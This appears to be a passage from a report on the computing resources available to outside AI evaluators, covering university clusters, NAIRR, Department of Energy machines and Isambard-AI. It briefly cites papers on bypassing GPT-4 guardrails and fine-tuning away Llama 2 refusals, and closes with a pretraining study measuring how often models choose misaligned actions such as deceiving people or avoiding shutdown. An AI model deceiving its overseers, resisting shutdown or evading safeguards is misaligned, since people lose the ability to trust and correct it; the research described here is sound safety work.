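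Contracts can deal with much of the problem. They can set the number of chip-hours and the support the evaluator will receive, give the evaluator the right to publish, and ban the developer from training on the tests. The developer can also provide a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If a neutral party can check the fingerprint against the model in use, the evaluator can confirm that the released version is the one they tested. Charnock and colleagues also recommend keeping that version available after newer ones replace it, so that other evaluators can repeat the tests and developers can't select the most flattering results.

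Technical methods could further reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. In principle, an evaluator could run secret tests on a secret model there without either side seeing the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators can't rely on such tools at scale until they are more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. Secure enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time. Neither method can yet replace access to a model with trillions of parameters.

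A secure site run by a neutral body, such as a government institute, would address both concerns. The developer would deliver the weights, and evaluators would work there and take out only their results. The developer couldn't watch the tests or ration the chips, and the evaluators couldn't copy the model. The site would need security as good as the developer's, because it would hold the same weights. It would also need at least 63 H100s to load the larger hypothetical model at 8 bits, and about 250 to finish the largest agent experiment within four weeks. Few outside groups could pay for that on their own, so the site would probably depend on public machines or a government budget.

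## What universities and nonprofits hold

Evaluators who want to run an open-weight model themselves usually start with the chips their employer already has. University press releases give the total number of chips installed, but an evaluator needs to know how many one project can use at the same time, and for how long.

### How much one academic could use in 2024

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues at Brown University surveyed researchers about the chips available to one person or project. They circulated the survey for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions in several countries replied, about 60% of them PhD students. The sample is small and self-selected, but few other sources report chip access at this level.

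The typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Most of these chips were older or smaller than the H100: RTX 3090s with 24 gigabytes of memory, A6000s with 48 and A100s with 80. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster 3 out of 5 or lower.

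Most of these researchers do not have enough GPU memory to load a frontier-scale model. Four A100s have 320 gigabytes, about a third of what the open reference model takes up at 8 bits. Sixteen could hold it, but only if the job can run across several servers, and 41% of respondents said their cluster did not allow this. The typical respondent did have enough chip time to fine-tune the model. Four A100s running for five days provide about as much computation as 150 H100-hours, judging by the chips' peak speeds, and training an adapter on 100 million tokens takes about 7 H100-hours.

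Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated what such researchers could train from scratch. They timed a few training steps for nine models with up to 7 billion parameters and extrapolated to the full run, after testing nearly 3,000 combinations of model, chips and software settings. Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 chips. With the best settings, it would take 18 days on four A100s, less than half the original chip time. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days on the same four chips, or 32 days on eight H100s.

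With default software settings, the Pythia models trained at about 17% of the chips' peak speed. The best settings were 4.3 times faster on average. An evaluator who doesn't tune the software could therefore need about three times the chip-hours estimated at 50% of peak speed.

### How fast institutions have grown

*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compiles figures for more than 50 institutions, counting only machines with at least 100 GPUs or a speed of at least 100 teraFLOP per second. It puts growth in computing capacity from 2020 to 2025 at 17.8% a year for universities, about 43% for national laboratories and about 78% for industry. Over five years, those rates would multiply capacity by 2.3, 6 and 18, so the ratio of industry's capacity to universities' would have grown about eightfold.

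These are compound annual growth rates, which come from the formula

(final capacity / initial capacity)^(1/years) − 1.

Shu and colleagues do not show how they calculated their growth rates, and the figures they give do not reproduce them. For the national laboratories, they cite a rise from 0.20 exaFLOP (billion billion FLOP) per second in 2020 to 1.74 in 2024, which is 72% a year, or 54% if spread over five years. They also write that the laboratories' capacity doubled roughly every 18 months, which would be 59% a year. For industry, they give no starting point and name two recent machines, one measured in 8-bit arithmetic and the other in 16-bit. For universities, they give no starting or final figure. The order of the three sectors is plausible, but the rates are too uncertain to project forward.

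The same caution applies to their total for US campuses, about 50 petaFLOP (million billion FLOP) per second. That is close to the sum of six machines they list, so it probably leaves out many smaller clusters. It is also based mostly on Linpack, a test that uses 64-bit numbers and poorly predicts a machine's speed at AI work.

The largest university machines have grown quickly since then. Texas A&M's VISION reached 34.82 petaFLOP per second on the June 2026 edition of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. That is about twice the speed of the fastest campus machine in Shu and colleagues' closing comparison, but it does not increase the compute available to a researcher elsewhere who has four A100s.

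### The largest university machines

Empire AI, a consortium of nine institutions in New York State, began in late 2024 with 96 H100s (Kantrowitz, *Universities, Woefully Under-Resourced for AI Research, Fight for Change*). By late 2026 it had five times as many chips (Columbia University, *Empire AI*). Most are in a second system, Beta, which uses NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. Beta cost $40 million and had more than 300 projects in its queue when it became fully available in August (UBNow, *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online*, 2026). The consortium broke ground on a larger permanent centre in November and expects to finish it in early 2028.

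Other universities have made purchases of similar size. The Texas A&M System says its VISION machine cost $45 million and was the fastest at any US university in the June ranking. The University of Florida paid $33 million for the newest chips in its machine, which has nearly 7,000 users (University of Florida, 2025). Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, announced an expansion to 1,144 chips in March 2026 (John, 2026, *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*). Carnegie Mellon rents its cluster from Google's cloud service (Carnegie Mellon University, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

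A university's chip count may include chips it hosts for others. UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025) counts more than 5,000 chips, but more than 4,000 of them are in Horizon, a machine that the National Science Foundation funds for researchers across the country. The university's own Center for Generative AI was expanding to just over 1,000 chips, according to UT Austin's *UT Doubles Size of One of World’s Most Powerful AI Computing Hubs* (2025).

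The table lists the main AI chips in each machine and the most that the institution's own pages offer one group.

| Machine | Chips | What one group can get |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, Kempner Institute | 424 H200s, 384 H100s, 144 A100s, 192 RTX PRO 6000s | nearly 400 H200s for one large project; 64 chips for 30 days for other Harvard faculty who win an award |
| UT Austin, Center for Generative AI | more than 1,000 (planned in November 2025) | – |
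| Texas A&M, VISION | 760 H200s | decided project by project |
| University of Florida, HiPerGator | 504 B200s | depends on how much the group pays in |
| Empire AI | 288 B200s, 144 H100s, 48 H200s | 2,000 chip-hours on the older system as a first allocation at Columbia |
| Carnegie Mellon | 296 H100s | up to 256 for research on language and foundation models; 40 shared by other fields |
| Stanford, Marlowe | 248 H100s | 192 for about a week |

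Newer chips also make large models easier to load. A server with eight B200s has 1,440 gigabytes of memory, more than enough to hold the open reference model at 8 bits. A group at Florida or in the Empire AI consortium can therefore avoid the slow links between servers that caused problems for respondents to the Brown survey.

### What one group can use at once

Of all universities, Stanford publishes the most detail about how it divides up its chips. According to Stanford HAI's *Apply for access to Marlowe*, each new faculty member gets 5,000 free chip-hours, though other users' jobs can interrupt theirs. A medium project gets up to 10,000 chip-hours to use over about 12 weeks, enough to run 16 chips for 26 days, and other jobs can't interrupt it. It costs $0.30 per chip-hour, or $3,000 for the full allocation, compared with $20,000 at Hyperstack's price.

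Larger reservations are possible but rare. The university scheduled its first run of a week or longer on 192 chips for May 2026, more than a year after the machine opened to researchers (Stanford HAI's *Events & Updates*). In an earlier 24-hour trial, training an 80-billion-parameter model on the same number of chips reached 45% utilisation, close to the 50% assumed for an H100-hour.

Marlowe delivered 3 million chip-hours in its first 22 months, about three-quarters of what its 248 H100s could have supplied running non-stop. More than 200 research groups had used it by November 2026. An equal split would give each group about 15,000 chip-hours, or roughly one chip running throughout those 22 months.

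Empire AI divides its capacity among its member institutions before any researcher applies. An hour on an older chip uses one service unit, and an hour on a B200 uses two. Each institution gets 700,000 units a year, enough to run 80 of the older chips all year. At Columbia, a research group's first allocation is up to 2,000 units, which lasts about five days on 16 older chips and costs the group $500 after the university's subsidy. Groups can ask for more, and Columbia decides case by case.

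At Florida, faculty must pay before they or their students can use the machine (University of Florida). Shu and colleagues reported in 2025, before the B200s arrived, that a group could buy a year's priority on one GPU for $260. It could also use idle chips, up to nine times as many as it had paid for, but at a much lower priority. At about 70% of the leading US research universities, groups that buy equipment get priority on it. An evaluator at one of them may be able to borrow many chips for a job that can stop and restart, such as a large set of independent test runs. A training run that needs all its chips at once is harder to schedule.

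Spare capacity can be scarce, however. NVIDIA, which makes VISION's chips, reports that the machine serves seven institutions and has 95–98% of its chips in use. On a machine that full, a large reservation makes other people's work wait. Harvard's expansion was meant to avoid this by leaving hundreds of other chips free while one project uses the H200s. But Harvard faculty outside the Kempner Institute have to compete for an award of up to 64 chips for up to 30 days, or at most about 46,000 chip-hours (Kempner Institute). Harvard University's *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Award recipients* names only two winners.

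Groups need storage as well as chips. Carnegie Mellon's cluster came with 48 terabytes of storage shared among all its users. Saving the activations from one layer of the open reference model over 3 billion tokens would take up 43 terabytes of that. Groups there can buy more storage for about $20 per terabyte per month.

Stanford and Columbia accept applications to use these machines only from their own faculty, so an outside nonprofit would need to partner with a professor there. The machines also seem poorly suited to holding a closed model's weights, because Stanford limits Marlowe to low- and moderate-risk data and Columbia warns users not to put sensitive data on Empire AI.

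### Nonprofits and clusters for safety research

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, runs a cluster for outside researchers who work on AI safety. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* describes 256 A100s, free to use, with a team to support users. Together, these chips can do arithmetic about as fast as 80 H100s. If each A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, the cluster has 20 terabytes in total, enough in principle to fine-tune every parameter of the open reference model, but only if nobody else is using the cluster. As of September 2025, CAIS accepted new outside applicants only if they had a safety research grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

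CAIS's cluster has supported many well-known safety papers, including one that presented an automatic way to bypass the guardrails of GPT-4 and other models. Another showed that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning could cut the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2 to below 1%. Both papers are examples of the work outside evaluators do, and both studied models from 2023.

Chip companies and cloud providers also donate computing time. NVIDIA offers academics up to 30,000 H100-hours, according to Vanderbilt University's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program*, but a project can use no more than eight chips at once. The grant would provide far more computation than most fine-tuning jobs need, but eight chips are too few to run the open reference model comfortably, even at 4 bits. Projects must also use NVIDIA's own models wherever possible.

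Shu and colleagues report that Google gives academic and nonprofit researchers free time on a shared pool of more than 1,000 of its AI chips, on condition that they publish their findings. In late 2024, Amazon announced a cluster of 40,000 of its chips for university laboratories and other researchers. Google and NVIDIA also develop AI models, so an evaluator testing their models on chips they donated has to consider the same independence problems as one working on a developer's machines.

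A nonprofit without a cluster or a university partner can rent chips. At Hyperstack's rate of $2 per chip-hour, 16 H100s cost about $280,000 for a year, and 64 cost $86,000 for four weeks. That rate is nearly seven times what Stanford charges its own faculty, but the nonprofit doesn't have to wait for an application cycle or share the chips with other groups.

### Is compute the main limit?

Researchers disagree about whether more chips are what would help them most. In late 2024, Fei-Fei Li and Russell Wald, who led Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told about 200 congressional staff that universities lacked the resources for even basic research on generative AI. Wald told Kantrowitz that all US universities together could not build a version of ChatGPT. Li and Wald were campaigning for a bill to fund a national computing resource for researchers.

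Wald's claim is about building a model, which takes far more compute than testing one, and the claim is weaker now than when Wald made it. Training Kimi K2, a much stronger model than the original ChatGPT, took about 1.65 million H100-hours by the earlier estimate. Marlowe alone has delivered nearly twice that. But to train such a model, Stanford would have had to give one project all of Marlowe for nine months, and the project would still have needed a capable team.

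The main evidence on the other side is *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers in the United States that Georgetown's CSET ran between late spring and July 2022. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, and two-thirds of those who completed it worked in academia. The contact list had about 31,000 names, so if everyone on it received the survey, fewer than 2% replied.

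Respondents considered skilled people more important than compute. Ninety percent said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their current project's budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

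Still, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project over the previous two years because they had too little compute. On this question, the survey found no significant difference between shortages of compute and shortages of people. The dissatisfaction in the Brown survey is compatible with these results, since Khandelwal and colleagues did not ask respondents to weigh compute against staff.

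There is good reason to doubt that the CSET result applies to frontier-scale models. The survey was run months before the release of ChatGPT and three years before Kimi K2. Few respondents could have had a trillion-parameter model to study, so they had little reason to want the chips needed to study one. The survey also included too few language-model researchers to support firm conclusions about that group. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that research on large foundation models takes a lot of compute, but suggest that this affects only a small minority of AI researchers. Outside evaluators of frontier-scale models are part of that minority.

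The survey may also have missed projects that researchers never seriously considered. It asked how often they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project, and someone with four chips is unlikely to plan an experiment that needs 64 and then reject it. One respondent described avoiding such projects: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Khandelwal and colleagues write that academic groups often forgo controlled experiments that would require training models from scratch.

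Heavy users of compute worried more than other respondents about having too little in the future, and academics among them worried most. Heavy users also chose compute more often as their first spending priority, according to CSET's summary. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who like compute-intensive work may simply choose it. They warn that offering chips to everyone could widen the gap between heavy users and the rest, because heavy users would be the most eager to take them.

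Talent still matters for frontier-scale work, where engineers' salaries could plausibly cost more than chip time. The CSET finding therefore probably holds for fine-tuning and probes if a group can already reserve 16 suitable chips. A group limited to four A100s can't load the model, however skilled its engineers are. Training a cross-layer transcoder for the whole model would take more chips than any machine in the table has, unless the group moved most of the data to slower memory.

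## The US National AI Research Resource

US researchers whose institutions have too few chips can apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads. NAIRR matches projects with time on machines that universities, federal laboratories and companies run, and distributes donated cloud credits and access to models. It has no supercomputer of its own. NSF launched it in January 2024 as a two-year pilot, following the plan of a task force that Congress had called for in 2020. By NSF's count, 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofits have joined as partners.

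One of NAIRR's four goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust", so outside evaluation fits its purpose. The applicant slides *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Michael, Middelkoop and Hart, 2026) include tests of existing models' capabilities, security and trust among their examples of suitable projects.

### How a project gets time

The pilot offers four kinds of project.

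| Type | Purpose | Length | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | most research | up to 12 months | three pages, reviewed monthly |
| Start-up | trying out one machine | up to 3 months | online form, reviewed within two weeks |
| Classroom | courses and training | depends on the course | three pages, reviewed much like research |
| Deep Partnership | joint work with a company | varies | varies |

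Researchers can apply at any time, and proposals that arrive by the 15th of a month normally go into that month's review. At least two reviewers judge whether the approach is feasible, whether the team has the experience to carry it out, and whether the project needs the chip time requested. A committee then assigns each successful project to a machine, and may change the amount of time or offer a different machine than the one requested. Applicants hear the result within three months, and setup takes another one to three weeks.

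An evaluator who applies on the day an open-weight model comes out could therefore wait almost four months to start work. Applying before the release is difficult, because Michael and colleagues tell applicants to wait until they can use the machine immediately. A start-up project provides faster access. The evaluator can use it to get the software running and measure how long a small version of the job takes, then base the full request on that measurement.

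Reviewers check the arithmetic in applications closely. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists requests that don't follow from the planned computation among the common pitfalls. One example it calls excellent multiplies a measured 500 A100-hours per training run by 200 runs, then divides the work between two machines, requesting 50,000 GPU-hours on one and 25,000 hours on Intel's AI chips on the other. A weaker example requests 18,000 hours on servers with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours, without showing how the applicants calculated that amount.

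### Who may apply

US nonprofits can apply themselves, without the faculty partner that most university clusters require. Universities and government agencies also qualify. The rules for companies are less clear. The 2024 call, which the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* reproduces, admitted start-ups and small businesses only if they had federal grants. By January 2026, Michael and colleagues had told applicants that commercial organisations "may be eligible". A company that evaluates models should ask whether it is eligible before writing a proposal.

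Everyone who uses an allocation must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, which excludes foreign evaluators such as the UK's AISI. Foreign citizens who work for a US organisation can take part, except on a few restricted machines.

By early 2025, nonprofits had submitted only 5% of requests to NAIRR, while the leading research universities had submitted 69%, according to *One Year In* by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software and contributes to NAIRR. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the same universities received roughly three-quarters of the computing time on the national machines that came before NAIRR, according to Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

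Some of NAIRR's conditions affect evaluators more than other researchers:

- Projects must make their results openly available. An evaluator who trains a model to reveal a dangerous skill may not want to publish the adapter or the training data, and should settle this with NAIRR before starting. The application has a place to declare restrictions on data and outputs.
- The award pays for no staff. NAIRR's *Frequently Asked Questions* tell applicants to have other funding for the research itself, so an evaluator still has to pay the engineers.
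- The committee that assigns machines includes a representative of every organisation that provides resources, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both providers. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can have their proposal hidden from the companies. If they win an award, however, NAIRR publishes the project's title, abstract and allocation.

### How large the awards are

NAIRR caps start-up awards but sets no upper limit on requests for research projects. University announcements give some idea of how much projects receive. New York University's engineering school announced 50,000 GPU-hours for work on vision models, and the University of Utah announced 20,000 GPU-hours for research on compressing language models. Both awards were on Delta, a machine in Illinois with 400 A100s and 400 slower A40s. If the projects used only A100s, the awards equal about 16,000 and 6,300 H100-hours,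 based on the chips' peak speeds. Universities probably announce large awards more often than small ones, so the typical award may be smaller than these.

NAIRR has supported AI safety research from the start. Its first 35 projects, announced in May 2024, included studies of language-model safety and security, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024). The center did not give the size of those awards.

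The best-documented project related to safety is *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models built for studying memorisation, in which a model stores parts of its training text. The researchers used 200,000 A100-hours (equivalent to about 63,000 H100-hours), which is 130 days of continuous use on their 64-chip cluster. If each chip had 80 gigabytes of memory, the cluster could have held the open reference model even at 16 bits. Hugging Face also provided more than 100 terabytes of storage for distributing the models, and engineers from NVIDIA and the San Diego centre supported the team.

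The chips for *Hubble* came from NVIDIA's cloud service, which is no longer a dependable source. NVIDIA pledged $24 million worth of computing on the service, but its offer was on pause by September 2025, as were Amazon's and Google's. NVIDIA's was still on pause in January 2026.

Evaluators who only need to send a model questions can apply for donated API credits. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. At the prices given earlier, the full $1 million would pay for 16 to 47 GPT-5.5 agent experiments of 10 billion tokens each, split among all the projects that receive credits. Anthropic offered ten researchers access to Claude, but only for work related to climate change.

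Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud service, and its offer includes tools for research on fairness, reliability and security. Its Deep Partnership for 2025–26 was much narrower. It offered up to $3.5 million in credits for drug discovery, new materials and chip design (AIM-AHEAD, *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*). Those topics would exclude most evaluation projects.

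### Capacity in 2024

The most detailed estimate of NAIRR's capacity dates from 2024 and is out of date. CSET put the combined peak speed of the six computing resources then in the pilot at 3.77 exaFLOP per second, which it equated to about 5,000 H100s. That conversion assumes about 750 teraFLOP per second per chip. At the 989 teraFLOP per second assumed for an H100-hour, the total equals about 3,800 chips.

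Projects could use only a small part of this capacity, because the machines also served other research. By mid-2024, NAIRR had granted them about 3.3 million GPU or node hours (a node is one server, which may contain several chips). CSET excluded 750,000 of these hours because NAIRR had not yet assigned them to particular machines, and calculated that the rest could deliver a total of 3.2e24 FLOP at peak speed across all projects. An H100 running at peak speed would take about 900,000 hours to deliver that much, which is a little over half the chip time estimated for Kimi K2's original training.

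The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee provided 87.5% of the capacity. It had more than 27,500 GPUs, but only projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine could apply, which was far more than a small evaluation group could have used. CSET expected Summit to shut down in October 2024, and it was no longer among the machines Michael and colleagues listed in January 2026. NSF's web page on NAIRR still lists time on Summit as part of the Department of Energy's contribution, so anyone who adds up the partners' pledges will overestimate what is available.

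Without Summit, the 2024 pool had the computing speed of only about 480 H100s.

### Capacity now

The pool has since gained five groups of newer chips. Michael and colleagues list them as H100s or Grace Hoppers, which combine an H100 with an NVIDIA CPU.

| Machine | Operator | Newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications, Illinois | 456 |
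| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 |
| Total | | 1,360 |

Four other machines together add 872 A100s, equivalent to about 275 H100s. The total is less than half of CSET's 2024 count, but more than three times that count without Summit. The newer chips are also better suited to large models. All five groups have more than the 16 chips needed to run the open reference model at 8 bits, though each centre decides how many chips one job may use.

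The 1,360 newer chips would supply 11.9 million chip-hours a year if they ran non-stop. NAIRR has served about 360 teams a year on average. If those teams shared all that time equally, each would get about 33,000 H100-hours. This is an upper limit, because other researchers use the same machines, some through ACCESS, NSF's general programme for allocating computing time.

Demand has far exceeded supply. By early 2025, researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours, according to OpenMined. The newer chips would take more than eight years to provide that much computing time, although many of the requests were probably for older, slower chips.

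Voltage Park, a cloud provider, made the largest single donation of any company, one million H100-hours. That is more computation than all the grants CSET could convert in 2024. It is enough to run 114 chips for a year and would cost $2 million at Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour. The donation is fixed, so the hours will run out unless the company renews it.

The number of projects grew from 35 in May 2024 to more than 250 by early 2025. NSF reported over 800 research projects when it announced the programme's new Operations Center. The San Diego centre reports about 900 for the pilot's first two and a half years, but that figure includes educators.

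### What the Operations Center pays for

On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would lead a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*, reports an award of $35 million over five years. NSF's announcement gives neither the amount nor the duration, but Allen and Taufer also report the $35 million.

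The $35 million pays for the organisation that connects researchers with machines. The Center will build and run a single website for applications, coordinate the institutions and companies that provide resources, train and support users, and take over suitable functions from the pilot. Neither Bruch nor NSF lists buying chips among the Center's tasks. At $2 an hour, the same money would rent about 400 H100s for the full five years.

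The Center could still help evaluators, since someone setting up adapter training on a trillion-parameter model may need a knowledgeable support engineer more than extra computing time. But any new chips will have to come from other programmes. The most important is NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, whose director, Dan Stanzione, expects it to provide the computing NAIRR users need for large projects. Its main machine, Horizon, has about three times as many chips as the five groups in the table combined. It is unclear how much of Horizon's time will go to NAIRR projects.

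NAIRR's long-term funding is also uncertain. Congress had not fully authorised or funded the programme by June 2025, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (2025). The CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill reintroduced that March, would write NAIRR into law and let it accept private donations, as OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes. The White House's AI Action Plan supports expanding the programme. Evaluators can also apply for some of the same machines through ACCESS, which approves small requests quickly, but NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. Losing ACCESS would leave evaluators more dependent on NAIRR.

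### Department of Energy machines

The Department of Energy runs much larger machines than any in NAIRR's pool. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, was built with nearly 38,000 AMD chips, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, with nearly 64,000 Intel chips. Outside researchers compete for time on them through a separate programme, INCITE, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). The 2024 call closed in mid-June, so an evaluator who misses a deadline may face a long wait. INCITE is meant for very large computations, and a job for 16 chips would be a poor fit. A cross-layer transcoder for the open reference model, which needs the memory of about 1,350 H100s, would fit better, but the team would have to adapt software written mainly for NVIDIA's chips. Smaller projects can apply through NAIRR for Argonne's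 AI Testbed, which has specialised systems from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq. Standard evaluation software is also hard to use on these systems, and the Groq system can run models but not train them.

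## Isambard-AI and other public machines in Europe

The UK has put most of its public AI computing into a single machine. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million and opened in July 2025. It has 5,448 chips, each about as fast as an H100. That is four times as many as the five groups of newer chips in NAIRR's pool combined. UK researchers and companies can use it for free but must compete for time.

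### The machine

Each chip is an NVIDIA GH200, which joins an H100 with 96 gigabytes of fast memory to a 72-core processor with 120 gigabytes of slower memory. According to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* (2025), the machine has 1,362 servers, or nodes, with four GH200s each. The university lists 864 gigabytes of memory per node, but only 384 gigabytes are fast. An evaluator should plan around the 384 gigabytes, because a model runs at full speed only from fast memory.

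The table estimates how many nodes the jobs described earlier would fill.

| Job | Memory | Nodes | Share of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the open reference model at 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 3, or 4 for long texts | 0.2–0.3% |
| Run it at 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 6 | 0.4% |
| Run the larger hypothetical model at 8 bits | 5 terabytes | 14 | 1% |
| Fine-tune all parameters of the open reference model, with the optimiser's data in slower memory | 16 terabytes | about 28 | 2% |
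| Train a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for it, in fast memory | 108 terabytes | 282 | 21% |

The advertised speed, over 21 exaFLOP per second, applies to 8-bit numbers. Like NVIDIA's top figure for the H100, it also appears to assume matrices that are half zeros. At 8 bits that figure doubles to 3,958 teraFLOP per second, or 21.6 exaFLOP for 5,448 chips. For ordinary matrices at 16 bits, the peak is

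5,448 × 989 teraFLOP ≈ 5.4 exaFLOP per second,

a quarter of the advertised speed. At 50% utilisation, the whole machine would deliver about 2.7 exaFLOP per second.

Running nonstop for a year, the machine would supply 5,448 × 8,760 hours, or about 48 million chip-hours. Each is roughly equivalent to one H100-hour, so renting that much compute at Hyperstack's price of $2 per hour would cost about $95 million.

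Storage is more limited. The machine has about 25 petabytes for all its users, and saving the activations from every layer of the open reference model over 3 billion tokens would take up a tenth of that.

Some software also needs adapting, because the GH200's processor uses the Arm design instead of the one found in most servers. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing runs the machine. Its director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, said in a mid-2026 interview on the centre's podcast, *Node to Node*, that parts of the software were not yet where the team wanted them.

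### Who gets time

The Centre cannot itself grant time. Its guide *Applying for Access* refers applicants to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency; the government's Sovereign AI programme; and the university. UKRI runs the open calls of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the national programme that includes Isambard-AI. The table combines the rules of all three bodies with the summary in the Centre's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

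| Route | Who may apply | Chip-hours per project | Time to use them | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | up to 10,000 | 3 months | open |
| Rapid Access | small and medium-sized UK organisations | up to 20,000 | 3 months | open |
| AI Open Access | UK researchers and AI developers working in priority sciences | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | closed in July |
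| Sovereign AI | UK start-ups | up to 1 million | – | first round closed |
| University of Bristol | its own staff | 4,000, or 14,000 with top-ups | 1 year | open |

Gateway is the natural starting point for an outside evaluator, with 10,000 chip-hours, the same as a medium project on Stanford's cluster. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* says successful applicants get access about a month after they apply, compared with up to four months for a NAIRR research project. Staff review each application lightly and sort it into one of three tiers. When machine time is short, they choose partly by lottery, with priority for applicants who have never used AIRR. A good proposal can fail by chance, but researchers may submit as many separate proposals as they like.

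Most organisations other than universities must also pay part of a project's cost. For a small organisation doing a feasibility study or industrial research, computing time can make up at most 70% of the total. If the programme valued the full award at $20,000 ($2 per chip-hour), the organisation would contribute about $8,600. That is less than three weeks of an engineer's time at the $15,000 a month assumed earlier.

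The largest awards come through AI Open Access. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) had a budget of 8 million chip-hours, a sixth of the machine's yearly capacity. This is enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. Applicants review one another's proposals, and a partial lottery again decides among the good ones. The government can pause a project if it needs the machine for urgent work.

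The call's priority areas are engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. The last includes new algorithms and software tools, so a proposal for a new interpretability method would probably fit better than one for a large set of tests. Testing AI models is not a priority area, even though the government grant's *Isambard AI Project Description* lists research that "informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety" among its purposes.

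Sovereign AI is a £500 million government programme that invests in British AI start-ups. Six companies were in the first group to receive computing time, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. If each used a million chip-hours within a year, they would together use an eighth of the machine's capacity for that year. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists "trust & assurance" as a focus area, so a start-up that tests AI models could apply if the programme opens another round.

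*The Isambard supercomputers* (Williams, 2025) puts the University of Bristol's own share of Isambard-AI at 5% in June 2025. That is about 2.4 million chip-hours a year. A new project gets 1,000 node-hours (4,000 chip-hours) and can request five top-ups of 500 node-hours each. The university typically sets up new projects within a week, much faster than the national routes.

The UK science ministry's *UK Compute Roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) guarantees "dedicated compute access" to AISI and Sovereign AI and lets each decide how to use its time. Neither the roadmap nor the current access rules give the size of either share. The government had already promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner, priority access in 2023. AISI therefore has more dependable access than any other evaluator, which matters more because NAIRR's rules exclude AISI.

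Everyone else faces heavy competition. About 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 people used Isambard-AI in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026). Even if the machine had run non-stop, an equal split would have given each project no more than 48,000 chip-hours. McIntosh-Smith said the machine was always full and that every call had drawn requests for far more time than was available.

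### Safety research on Isambard-AI

The University of Bristol describes two AI safety studies run on Isambard-AI. Both trained small models from scratch to find out how training text shapes a model's behaviour, which requires control over all of that text.

The first came from Geodesic Research, working with AISI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed most text about AI. For two others, they made about 1% of the training text invented articles, stories and papers in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

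They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added texts | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
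| Texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

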